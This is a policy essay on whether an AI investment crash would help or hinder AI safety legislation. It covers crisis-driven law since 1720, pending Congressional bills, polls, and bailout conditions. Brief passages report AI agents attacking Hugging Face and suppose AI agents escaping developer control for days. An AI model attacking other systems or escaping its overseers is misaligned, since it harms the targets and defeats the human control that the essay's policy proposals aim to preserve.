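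Europe acted more slowly than the United States after 2008 but undid much less of its new regulation. Coffee argues that this is because no single election can change who controls the European Union, so lobbyists have to win over many governments. This suggests that the EU's AI Act might survive a bust better than an American law would, though the Commission has already proposed, during the boom, to delay part of it.

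Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that Congress tends to pass its most important financial laws in the middle of a crisis, with little regard for their cost. Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, required audit committees made up entirely of independent directors. In *Quack Corporate Governance*, Romano (2005) found four studies of whether such independence improves a company's performance, and none showed that it did. But the law's main purpose was to prevent fraud, not to improve performance.

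Coffee accepts that crisis laws contain mistakes but thinks Congress and regulators usually correct them quickly. For instance, Sarbanes-Oxley led to expensive audits of companies' internal controls, and regulators relaxed the audit requirement for smaller companies in 2006. He worries more that there would be no reform without a crisis.

The two scholars also disagree about how long the laws last. Romano argues that repealing a law is as hard as passing one, and that large banks come to like rules that keep out new competitors. She quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then the head of Goldman Sachs, who said that burdensome regulation sometimes acted as "a bit of a moat" around its business. Dodd-Frank fits both accounts because it is still law but has lost some of its force. An AI safety law could also stay in place but have little effect, if its threshold were so high that it covered almost no models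 or if there were too few inspectors.

Romano proposes giving crisis laws an expiry date. As The Regulatory Review explains, Congress would set criteria in advance and review each law after five or six years. This is attractive for AI because thresholds based on training compute go out of date quickly. But a safety law passed after a bust might come up for renewal during the next boom, when AI companies would have the most money to fight it.

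### The record since 1720

The table measures each delay from the start of the crash to the day the law received final approval.

| Crash | Law | Delay | Harm addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Sea Bubble, September 1720 | Bubble Act, June 1720 | Passed about 3 months before the crash | Companies raising money without official permission |
| Wall Street crash, October 1929 | Securities Act, May 1933 | 3 years 7 months | Misleading sales of new shares |
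| Wall Street crash, October 1929 | Securities Exchange Act, June 1934 | 4 years 7 months | Market manipulation and poor disclosure |
| Dot-com crash, from March 2000 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 2002 | 2 years 4 months | Accounting fraud |
| Financial crisis, September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, July 2010 | 1 year 10 months | Bank failures and unfair lending |
| Crypto crash, from May 2022 | GENIUS Act, July 2025 | 3 years 2 months | Digital dollars without enough reserves behind them |

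Parliament passed the Bubble Act while prices were still high, although Coffee describes it as an angry reaction to the crash. He also notes that the South Sea Company supported the act to get rid of competitors. The act is therefore an example of regulation during a boom, and of a large company using regulation against smaller ones.

The long delay in regulation after the 1929 crash had a political cause. President Hoover stayed in office for more than three years after the crash, and Congress passed the Securities Act less than three months after Franklin Roosevelt replaced him. Dodd-Frank also followed a change of president. If AI investment collapsed in 2027, Trump, who opposes strict AI regulation, would remain in office until January 2029, and Congress could override his veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. A better opportunity to regulate might come after the 2028 election,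 but AI systems could be very different by then.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act owed more to scandal than to losses. Share prices had been falling for almost two years before the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 and investors learned how much debt it had hidden. A crash without a scandal can lead to little new law. In October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 23 percent in one day, but no recession followed, and Congress passed only a modest law in response, three years later. But anger at losses is sometimes enough. *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* gives the example of China, which created its securities regulator after investors rioted in Shenzhen in 1992.

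The 2022 crypto crash showed why stablecoins need reserves, but the political support for regulating them came from the next boom. Stablecoins are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. In May 2022 a stablecoin called TerraUSD lost almost all its value, and in November the crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt. Members of Congress had drafted stablecoin bills by then, but none became law. Congress did not pass the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, until July 2025, in the same week that the price of bitcoin reached a record. The new president was friendly to crypto, and much of the industry wanted the law because it made stablecoins respectable.

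### The online privacy law that never passed

In May 2000, two months after internet shares began to fall, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted three to two to ask Congress for a law to protect privacy online. The agency had relied on companies to regulate themselves, and had then surveyed websites to see whether they followed four basic practices: telling visitors what data they collected, giving them a choice about its use, letting them see it, and keeping it secure. Only 20 percent of a random sample of sites that collected personal data at least partly followed all four, compared with 42 percent of the most popular sites.

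On October 4, 2001, the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, dropped the agency's call for a new privacy law. He said it was too soon to conclude that anyone could write a workable one, and pointed to the confusing privacy notices that banks had recently sent their customers under another law. Instead, he promised to enforce existing laws more strictly, with 50 percent more resources for privacy, and to create a national list of people who did not want telemarketing calls.

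The bust is a possible explanation, since by then the Nasdaq was more than two-thirds below its peak and a lawmaker could easily have thought that struggling internet companies did not need another expense. But the early part of the bust did not deter the FTC, which made its request after the index had already fallen by about a third.

The September 11 attacks are another possible cause. Peter Swire, who had been President Clinton's chief adviser on privacy, later said that the attacks changed everything because the government's attention moved from privacy to security. Shoshana Zuboff emphasizes this shift in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). The attacks probably made a privacy law harder to pass. But Muris's program probably took longer to prepare than the 23 days between the attacks and his speech.

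The change of government best explains the FTC's decision. Both Republican commissioners had objected to the request in May 2000, when they were in the minority. President Bush then appointed Muris to replace the Democratic chairman, who had voted for it. His appointment gave the Republicans a three-to-two majority, enough to reverse the agency's position even without a bust or an attack.

Privacy also kept some support in Congress. Senator Ernest Hollings introduced an online privacy bill in April 2002, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it a month later, but the full Senate never voted on it. The bust may have made the bill's opponents more persuasive when they argued about cost, though it is hard to say by how much.

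The dot-com bust did lead to a much narrower privacy rule. When the online shop Toysmart failed in 2000, it tried to sell its customers' records after promising never to share them, and the FTC sued. Congress addressed such sales in a 2005 bankruptcy law, which created the role of privacy ombudsman. A court later appointed one in 23andMe's bankruptcy. The law dealt with a problem that bankruptcies had made obvious but did not address online privacy in general.

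### Safety laws usually follow accidents

American drug law is a good test of whether crashes lead to regulation, because Congress considered a drug bill through most of the Great Depression. In 1933, the year Congress passed the Securities Act, reformers introduced a bill to strengthen the weak drug law of 1906. It made little progress for years, despite a popular president, large Democratic majorities and widespread anger at business.

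In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The law did not require safety tests, and the company had done none. Officials could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. In June 1938 Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

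Something similar happened with drug regulation in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices, and his bill was in trouble. That summer Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold in many other countries, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it for sale in the United States. In October Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked. The law left out Kefauver's proposals to lower prices by weakening drug patents.

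Both laws also came soon after sharp falls in American share prices, which dropped by about half between March 1937 and March 1938 and by more than a quarter in the first half of 1962. The falls may have weakened the companies' influence a little. But the laws dealt with untested drugs, and the much deeper crash of 1929 had not been enough to get the earlier bill passed. The thalidomide disaster happened mostly abroad and still led to an American law, so an AI accident in another country might do the same.

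Romano notes that Congress responds to environmental disasters much as it does to financial crises. But legislatures sometimes regulate without a crisis. Congress passed a law on children's online privacy in 1998, in the middle of the internet boom, and California passed its AI safety law in 2025, before any catastrophe.

A financial law passed after a crash can also include provisions unrelated to the crash. Dodd-Frank requires companies to report whether their products contain certain minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbors, because armed groups there profited from mining. Campaigners had an earlier bill ready, and its supporters got the provision added to Dodd-Frank, which was going to pass anyway. A short AI safety provision might pass in the same way. The minerals rule was later weakened, much as Coffee would expect. A court struck down part of it in 2014,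 and the agency in charge relaxed its enforcement in 2017.

### What reformers have ready for an AI crash

Ramzanali's report contains the most detailed plan for what Congress should do after an AI crash. He thinks Congress wrote Dodd-Frank too quickly, with too few ambitious proposals to choose from. In the interview *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), he named one exception, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had argued for such an agency before the crisis, so Congress had a worked-out proposal ready. Many of the larger proposals for changing the banks appeared about five years too late.

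His proposals on financing aim at the arrangements most likely to spread losses. Congress would:

- ban suppliers from investing in their own customers, if this circular financing turned out to be a direct cause of the crash;
- ban large debt deals that do not fully disclose where the money comes from;
- stop listed companies from moving debts into separate vehicles without reporting them;
- require public disclosure of how every data center is financed;
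- end state and local subsidies for data centers.

Data center subsidies can be generous. In Missouri, a project that invests $25 million and creates ten jobs can avoid all state and local sales taxes. In the interview, Ramzanali compared this with his parents' ice cream shop, which employs eight people.

He also wants the Justice Department to prosecute any fraud that a crash reveals, which would need no new law. Prosecutors charged about 1,000 people after the savings and loan crisis and convicted more than 800 of them. After 2008, only one American banker went to prison. As of March 2026, Ramzanali had found no evidence of criminal fraud in the AI industry, though he noted that some experts question how companies account for the falling value of their chips. Prosecutions could also help new regulation last, because a trial would give the public the kind of villain that Coffee thinks helped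 preserve the laws of the 1930s.

The last large part of Ramzanali's plan is a new federal agency for digital markets, responsible for privacy, competition and transparency. It could require AI developers and cloud companies to treat customers equally and make their products work with competitors'. He would also separate AI developers from data center owners, create a public cloud, expand unemployment insurance and ban advertising based on tracking people.

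Almost none of Ramzanali's plan concerns catastrophic risk. The main exception is a rule requiring cloud companies to check their customers. Public records of data center financing might also be useful, because they would show who owned the largest sites and who had promised to rent them. Ramzanali chose to limit his report to financial crises and set aside others, such as a national security incident. Lawmakers who adopted his plan in a hurry would therefore have a law that barely mentioned other risks, though his choice of scope doesn't imply that he thinks those risks are small.

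MacCarthy (2025) warns in *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts* that if a utility builds power plants for data centers that later close, its other customers may have to pay for the plants. He wants regulators to charge data centers separately for the plants and grid connections they need, collect part of the money in advance, and require the owners to guarantee minimum payments even if they use less power than expected. These protections would have to be in place before a crash because companies that have gone bankrupt cannot pay the charges.

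MacCarthy also recommends that governments buy unwanted power equipment cheaply and support practical uses of AI in hospitals, schools and public services. He opposes subsidies for training ever larger models, partly because he thought in November 2025 that models were probably about as good as they would get. They have improved a great deal since then, so that part of his argument now looks wrong, though his advice about electricity bills does not depend on it. He does not discuss catastrophic risk, and a government that shared his view of progress would see little need to prepare for more dangerous models.

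### The safety bills already before Congress

Members of Congress have written a separate set of proposals on catastrophic risk, all without a crash. One is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, from the summer of 2026. In July, *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described it as possibly the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

The Senate became more active in September. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would place AI companies under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The negotiators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof of those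 steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also override state AI laws.

Fear of dangerous AI also contributed to this activity. Ya Libnan's longer version of the Reuters story, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), reports growing alarm after Jacob Coxon said he had resigned from Anthropic, partly because people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. AI shares fell on September 14, but only after industry leaders had called for a slowdown, and Gold had reported on the bill before that.

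The bill's supporters had a problem to point to and a proposal to address it, but the political conditions were poor. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and continued opposition from Trump. By September 16 there was almost no chance of a law before the November elections, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

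By early December, after the elections, members of Congress had proposed stronger bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and three members of the House, including the Republican Celeste Maloy, have published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the Senate draft from September, none of them would override stronger state laws.

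The MONITOR Act goes furthest, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official. They also report that a White House group, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. So the administration may be less resistant to a law than the president's public opposition to regulation suggests, at least if the law left the administration in control.

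AI shares fell sharply while members were preparing these bills, so a falling market does not automatically make Congress lose interest in safety. But drafting a bill demands very little of a politician, and none of the three has become law. The elections, the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks and the scandal at Nvidia all happened in the same months, so nobody can isolate the effect of share prices.

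A deeper crash would probably help Ramzanali's proposals more than these bills. Congress would hold hearings about hidden debts, lost pensions and electricity bills, and much of the resulting law would be written by the banking committees, whose members might never have worked on AI safety. The two agendas overlap most easily on a new regulator, which both Ramzanali and supporters of the safety bills want. If Congress created an agency for digital markets after a crash, those supporters could ask for it to include a department for evaluating models. The department would need its own budget and technical staff, because an agency created out of anger about accounting would mostly hire accountants and lawyers.

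### Deregulation as relief

After a crash, AI companies would have their own proposals, which could include loosening rules. In April 2012, less than two years after passing Dodd-Frank and with American unemployment still above 8 percent, Congress passed the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act with support from both parties. The act exempted many newly listed companies from the outside audits of internal controls required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Its supporters argued that cheaper access to investors would help young companies hire people.

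Regulators loosened rules after the telecommunications bust as well. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission decided that local telephone companies would not have to share with competitors the new fiber-optic lines they ran to homes. Telephone companies and equipment makers, many of them still suffering from the bust, had argued that the old sharing rules discouraged investment.

After an AI bust, developers could similarly ask for faster data center permits, protection from lawsuits or a delay in safety testing. Since there is no comprehensive federal safety law to weaken, the most valuable request would probably be for Congress to override the laws of California and New York. In 2025, before any bust, the House voted for such a ban on state regulation. Such relief also requires no government spending, which would appeal to a government whose tax revenue had just fallen.

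Companies would be asking when their reputations were poor, especially if a crash had exposed fraud. Coffee's account suggests that they would do better to wait until voters cared more about jobs than about punishment. They might not have to wait long if the bust stayed within the technology industry, because many voters would never become angry enough to demand a law, and towns with half-built data centers would want construction to resume immediately.

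## Whether a crash would discredit warnings of catastrophic AI risk

The safety bills before Congress are based on the assumption that AI could soon be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Few lawmakers can check that themselves, so they rely on experts, many of whom have also told them that AI will transform the economy. If AI investment collapsed, lawmakers might decide that the experts had been wrong about both.

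### Why experts on AI risk are exposed

Leicht argues that most experts on frontier AI earned their credibility by correctly predicting faster progress than others expected. Their advice that governments prepare early likewise depends on AI mattering more than markets and institutions assume. To persuade officials, they have emphasized the most impressive test results and the largest investment figures, and avoided discussing their doubts. Officials keep old memos and meeting notes, so after a crash they could easily compare the experts' claims with what happened.

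Leicht expects four consequences:

1. The people who have been best at getting officials to take AI seriously would lose credibility. AI developers would lose the most, because they made the boldest predictions in public.
2. Policies that promote AI would lose credibility too. Environmentalists, copyright holders and unions could say they had been right to oppose special treatment for the industry.
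3. Proposals to prevent catastrophes would lose support, because the largest dangers usually assume rapid progress. These proposals already lack a political home, since many on the right dislike regulation and many on the left doubt Silicon Valley's claims about how powerful AI will become.
4. Populist campaigns against AI would become more attractive, because politicians could dismiss what experts say about its effects.

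The second and fourth consequences could still lead to more regulation. A state that banned new data centers out of anger at the industry would slow AI development, whatever its lawmakers thought about catastrophic risk. But the ban would not restrict dangerous models in existing data centers.

Lost credibility could also make a bust worse. Leicht points out that the industry needs government help with permits, energy and copyright, and that governments are important customers. If officials lost interest in AI, investors would expect less of this help and might sell more shares.

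AI could change the world even if many of its investors lost money, so a crash would not mean that AI was unimportant. Investors put money into particular companies and data centers, and Leicht notes that some of these investments can succeed only if others fail. If a few countries end up running AI models for the whole world, data centers that other governments built for their own use will lose money. If general-purpose models can do everything, companies that sell specialized products built on those models will struggle.

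### The case that the warnings are hype

Some critics think the warnings deserve to lose credibility. On Hendrix's podcast, the journalist Brian Merchant said developers were selling artificial general intelligence as an "everything machine". He argued that they have to keep making this promise to keep building at the present rate, because a smaller one would not justify the cost. In a 2023 *Los Angeles Times* column, *Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be*, he similarly argued that a company that calls its product frighteningly powerful is also advertising it. In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and Alex Hanna treat predictions of an AI paradise and an AI apocalypse as two versions of the same hype.

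The most persuasive argument that a crash would discredit the warnings is about what AI can do rather than share prices. The companies' promises and the warnings both depend on the assumption that AI will soon match or surpass people at most tasks, and much of the evidence for that comes from companies that profit when others believe it. If customers stopped paying because the systems couldn't do what the companies had promised, that assumption would look wrong, and people would have good reason to doubt the warnings too.

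Suspicion about the motives behind these warnings is less convincing now than it was in 2023. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic to warn the public, and AI shares fell when Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, which suggests that such warnings are not effective advertising. Developers might still want regulation that keeps out competitors. But a warning can be both self-interested and true, and academics with no AI products to sell have given similar warnings.

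Share prices are also weak evidence about what AI can do. A share's price depends on how much profit the owners will receive, how long they must wait for it, and what they could earn elsewhere. Ryan Cummings, the economist on Hendrix's podcast, explained that investors will pay much less for $100,000 if they have to wait 50 years for it. Even a payment of $100,000 due in 20 years is worth only about $45,600 today at an interest rate of 4 percent, and about $37,700 at 5 percent. A one-point rise in rates therefore cuts its value by 17 percent, even if the technology hasn't changed.

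Investors can also misread technical news. Leicht thinks they overreacted to DeepSeek's cheap R1 model and underreacted to OpenAI's o-series, which showed how much performance improves when a model uses more computing on each answer. But if share prices are weak evidence of AI's progress, that is true in a boom as well as a crash. Experts who used investment figures to impress officials during the boom would find it awkward to dismiss them after a crash.

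Sales are better evidence than share prices because they show whether customers find AI useful. But a system that customers don't find useful can still be dangerous. An accountant has little use for a system that makes a serious mistake in one job out of ten, while a criminal who uses the same system to break into computers may need it to succeed only once in a hundred attempts.

### How the cause of a bust would matter

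A bust should change someone's estimate of the risk only if it is more likely in a world where dangerous AI is near than in a world where it isn't, or less likely. The usual formula is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the event if dangerous AI is near ÷ chance of the event if it is not).

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI capable of causing a catastrophe will exist within ten years. The table shows how three kinds of bust might change this estimate. The ratios in the middle column are invented for illustration.

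| What caused the bust | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Financing dried up while models kept improving | 1 | 20 percent |
| Models stopped improving | 1/3 | 8 percent |
| A serious accident, or a model too dangerous to sell | 3 | 43 percent |

The senator would learn almost nothing about the risk from a failure of financing. A stall in AI progress would be real evidence against the warnings, although an 8 percent chance of something so dangerous is still high. The stall might also be temporary. Criminals could keep misusing existing models, so a stall would discredit warnings about misuse less than warnings about superintelligence.

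A bust that began with an accident would support the warnings, but only if the accident showed something about more powerful systems. A government might also block a harmless model because of a panic. A senator would need to know exactly what had gone wrong to judge whether the bust supported the warnings.

Most people would not reason this carefully. Voters would see falling prices. Experts would argue about the cause and probably favor the explanation that fit their existing opinions. Even an honest observer could mistake one company's weak sales, such as OpenAI's in the autumn of 2026, for a general stall.

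### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after more than two years of speculation, and many users were disappointed. Two days later David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong." He argued that people had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others far behind, but the leading models were performing about equally well. Leicht reported that policymakers were already asking many questions about whether GPT-5 was a flop and what that meant for AI.

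Sacks had a point about the close competition, but GPT-5 was weak evidence that progress had slowed. Leicht thought OpenAI had chosen to use the name for a better product rather than a large advance in capability. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. For OpenAI's o3, released less than four months earlier, the figure was about an hour and a half. At that rate, task length would double roughly every six months, close to METR's long-term trend. Users were disappointed because they had expected much faster progress than that.

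Some forecasters came to expect powerful AI later than they had before. Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. In November 2025 he said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, and by then his own forecast was around 2030. Others, including MacCarthy and Chatham House, thought models were reaching a plateau.

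Models then improved rapidly in 2026, so an official who stopped worrying because of GPT-5 would have been mistaken within about a year.

The disappointment did not stop legislation, either. California passed its AI safety law the month after GPT-5's release. In December, New York's governor signed a similar bill, which the legislature had passed in June, before the release. Legislators in both states had long been working on these laws, so their passage is weak evidence about whether GPT-5 made it harder to start new ones. The episode suggests that a disappointing release can quickly change what officials say about AI risk, but that bills already in progress can survive it.

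### Falling shares and growing alarm in autumn 2026

The market falls of autumn 2026 are another test of whether falling markets discredit the warnings, because evidence of danger was growing at the same time. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in September, soon after Coxon's resignation, a senior safety researcher at one of the two largest AI companies publicly gave AI a more than one in ten chance of killing everyone within ten years. AI-assisted cyberattacks increased during the autumn, and developers released more capable models.

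Falling prices alone do not seem to be enough to discredit the warnings. Prices fell in November, but by early December lawmakers had proposed stronger safety bills, and a White House group had told frontier developers to hire outside auditors.

This is only weak evidence against Leicht's prediction. Shares fell mostly because of the scandal at Nvidia, high interest rates and OpenAI's sales. Data center spending was still at a record, so a politician could hardly claim the AI boom had ended. The incidents also gave lawmakers new reasons to worry, which could have hidden any credibility experts lost because of the market. A better test would be a long fall in investment during a year with few incidents.

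### What polls show about fear of AI

Americans were already worried about AI before the November falls. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on September 30, found that 38 percent of adults were very concerned, and 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys on general attitudes to AI, the latest from mid-October, and found more negative than positive answers in each.

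These polls all predate November, so they provide a baseline but cannot show whether the falls changed anyone's mind. Only a later poll that repeated Quinnipiac's question could begin to show that. A differently worded poll would not be comparable, because wording strongly affects the answers. The table lists Quinnipiac's result alongside those from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Yahoo News survey cited by SmarterArticles, a later YouGov survey on technology, and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

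| Date | Source | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | YouGov | AI is among the three likeliest causes of human extinction | 16% |
| October 2025 | SmarterArticles | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| March 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| May–June 2026 | Jain | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

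The pollsters also find people in different ways. Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers, while YouGov surveys people who have signed up to take part. Roser warns that polls of volunteers can be badly wrong. In one, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, only 3 percent did.

YouGov's polls are more useful because they repeat the same question. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43 percent that November and 36 percent by the end of 2024, as MarketingProfs reports. It rose again in YouGov's polling after March 2025. Concern therefore fell for nearly two years while AI shares soared, then rose while the boom continued, so it doesn't seem to follow the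 market in either direction.

The disappointment over GPT-5 had no obvious effect on public concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that 50 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in a 2025 survey taken before GPT-5's release, compared with 52 percent in June 2026. But the question is about AI in daily life rather than catastrophic risk, and a brief change in the autumn of 2025 could have disappeared by the following summer.

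Fear of AI has also become more partisan. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. This gives safety proposals a stronger constituency on the left than Leicht saw in 2025. It could also make Republicans quicker to treat a crash as proof that Democrats were wrong about AI risk.

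Many people who are afraid of AI do not treat it as a political priority. Jain found that 27 percent of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. In a recession, concern about jobs and prices would probably push AI further down the list, even if people were just as afraid of it.

A bust might not surprise the public much, either. In a February 2026 poll, YouGov (2026) found that most Americans had little trust in AI and that most thought companies were investing too much in it. Someone who holds both opinions could watch AI shares collapse without changing either. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so they have little public credibility left to lose. Independent researchers may have more credibility, and could lose it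 if people think of them as part of the industry.

Leicht's argument is mainly about officials, whose views national polls do not measure. Even if voters remained just as afraid of AI, congressional staff could stop returning safety experts' calls.

### Whether to stay quiet or commit in advance

Leicht advises experts who have staked their reputations on fast progress to stay out of sight after a crash until interest in AI recovers. An expert who insisted that they had predicted only a technical trend, and never a rise in share prices, might be right, but each public appearance would remind people of what the expert used to say.

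Leicht also thinks it is mostly pointless to publish doubts in advance, because the qualifications in experts' forecasts have never reached the public and skeptics would quote any new ones as a sign that collapse was near. Altman talked about a bubble in 2025, and Leicht suspects Altman wanted quotations to point to later. He thinks most policymakers saw through it.

After an AI crash, staying quiet would make sense for an executive whose predictions helped sell shares, but it would be much riskier for people who want a law passed. If lawmakers rushed as they did after WorldCom's fraud, they would mostly hear about debts and lost pensions. If safety experts stayed quiet, nobody would explain to lawmakers why a financing failure is such weak evidence about the risk from AI. Silence would also support critics' suspicion that no event could count against the warnings.

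Experts could say in advance what would change their minds. A forecaster might write that they would halve their estimate of the risk of catastrophe in the next decade if no leading developer's new models improved on a fixed set of difficult tasks for a year. They could add that they would double the estimate if AI agents escaped their developer's control for several days, and that a fall in share prices would not change it. The forecaster has to specify a measure, a period and the size of the change, because otherwise they could explain away almost any result.

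This can draw the kind of attention Leicht wants experts to avoid. In January 2026, for example, the Guardian reported Kokotajlo's later dates under a headline about an expert delaying AI's possible destruction of humanity. But Kokotajlo changed his forecast during a boom, so nobody could call it an excuse for a crash. Leicht's objection is strongest against experts who mention only their doubts and wait until prices have started to fall to do so. Forecasters who also say what would make them more worried are harder to quote as skeptics.

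Advocates can also propose laws that do not depend on when dangerous AI arrives. A rule that applies only to models with a specified dangerous ability costs little beyond testing if no developer ever builds one. A lawmaker who doubts that superintelligence is close could still vote for it.

Leicht thinks a small crash could be useful if experts kept their credibility, because it might separate safety policy from the success of AI products. Some of the most serious risks come from unreleased systems that developers use internally. Customers and shareholders can't judge those systems, so officials would need the right to inspect them as much in a bust as in a boom.

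## Bailouts of AI firms and the safety conditions that could be attached

An AI company that needs public money to survive might have to accept safety inspections that Congress has never made compulsory. Governments have attached conditions to most large rescues, usually about pay, jobs and dividends. They could add conditions about AI safety, but they would have little time to write them during a rescue.

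### Overt and covert bailouts

After the savings and loan crisis, the law professor Cheryl Block (1992), in *Overt and Covert Bailouts*, divided government rescues into two types. As summarized in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026), an overt bailout uses direct public money or credit guarantees. A covert bailout helps a struggling business in ways that hide the aid's purpose and who benefits, such as looser regulation, tax relief or protection from competition.

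A 2008 tax ruling shows how a covert bailout can work. On September 30, the Internal Revenue Service let a bank that bought another bank use more of the purchased bank's losses to reduce its own taxes. Three days later, Wells Fargo announced that it would buy Wachovia, a large failing bank, without direct government help. In February 2009, Congress, which had not voted on the change, canceled the ruling for later purchases. Washington University in St. Louis' *Businesses still benefitting from hidden federal bailouts* lists other hidden help from those years, including expanded tax credits and Federal Reserve programs outside the federal budget.

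An overt bailout usually involves a contract, and the government can write conditions into it. Covert help often goes to every company that qualifies, with no promises required in return.

### What a rescue would look like

A frontier developer in trouble would need cash to pay for computing and staff. The government could lend it money, buy its shares or pay years in advance for the use of its models. If OpenAI's revenue stayed flat and it spent as planned, it would need about $95 billion a year, nearly twice what the Treasury put into General Motors. The government would probably insist that OpenAI first renegotiate its computing contracts. That would pass some of the losses to its suppliers, which might then ask for help too. The government could also help a developer covertly, such as by protecting it from lawsuits or overriding state safety rules with a federal law.

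A neocloud mostly needs to refinance its debts. The government could guarantee its bonds, or lend to it during bankruptcy, with the new loan repaid before older ones. The government could also rent or buy the neocloud's data centers, which would give the government computing power. It could help covertly, for example through rules that make the neocloud's debt easier to sell.

**A lender**, such as a life insurer or private credit fund, might need cash because it could not sell its data center loans. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the Federal Reserve can make emergency loans only to solvent firms and only through programs open to many borrowers, so it would probably lend to a whole group of funds or insurers and take data center debt as collateral. Insurance regulators could also help covertly by letting insurers hold less capital against the same debt.

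Safety conditions are hardest to attach to the rescue of a lender, because lenders do not train AI models. But the Federal Reserve could refuse to accept a data center loan as collateral unless the borrower kept a record of its chips and checked its customers. Lenders would then have a reason to require both in their loan contracts before a crisis.

### Requests, stakes and relief so far

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen." Such a guarantee would have let OpenAI borrow more cheaply, with taxpayers covering losses if it defaulted. Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had confused her point about government and industry both investing in AI.

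The next day David Sacks wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI." He said that the United States had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed. Altman also said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers.

However, OpenAI had asked for a different kind of help. In an October 27 letter to the White House, it proposed extending a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers. The credit would be worth $3.5 billion for a $10 billion project that qualified in full. Companies were not in distress at the time, so OpenAI was requesting a subsidy rather than a rescue. In a bust, the same credit would fit Block's description of a covert bailout.

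In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses and share the returns with citizens. The fund would spread the gains from AI more widely, but it would also give every voter a small financial reason to oppose rules that reduced AI companies' profits.

President Trump prefers direct government stakes. After the government took almost a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, he wrote that he would make deals like that "all day long." His officials have since discussed a stake in Nvidia.

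Federal support for data centers was already growing. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists a $1 billion loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to power Microsoft's data centers. The institute's *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach* notes that a July 2025 executive order directed the commerce secretary to start a financial support program for certain data center projects.

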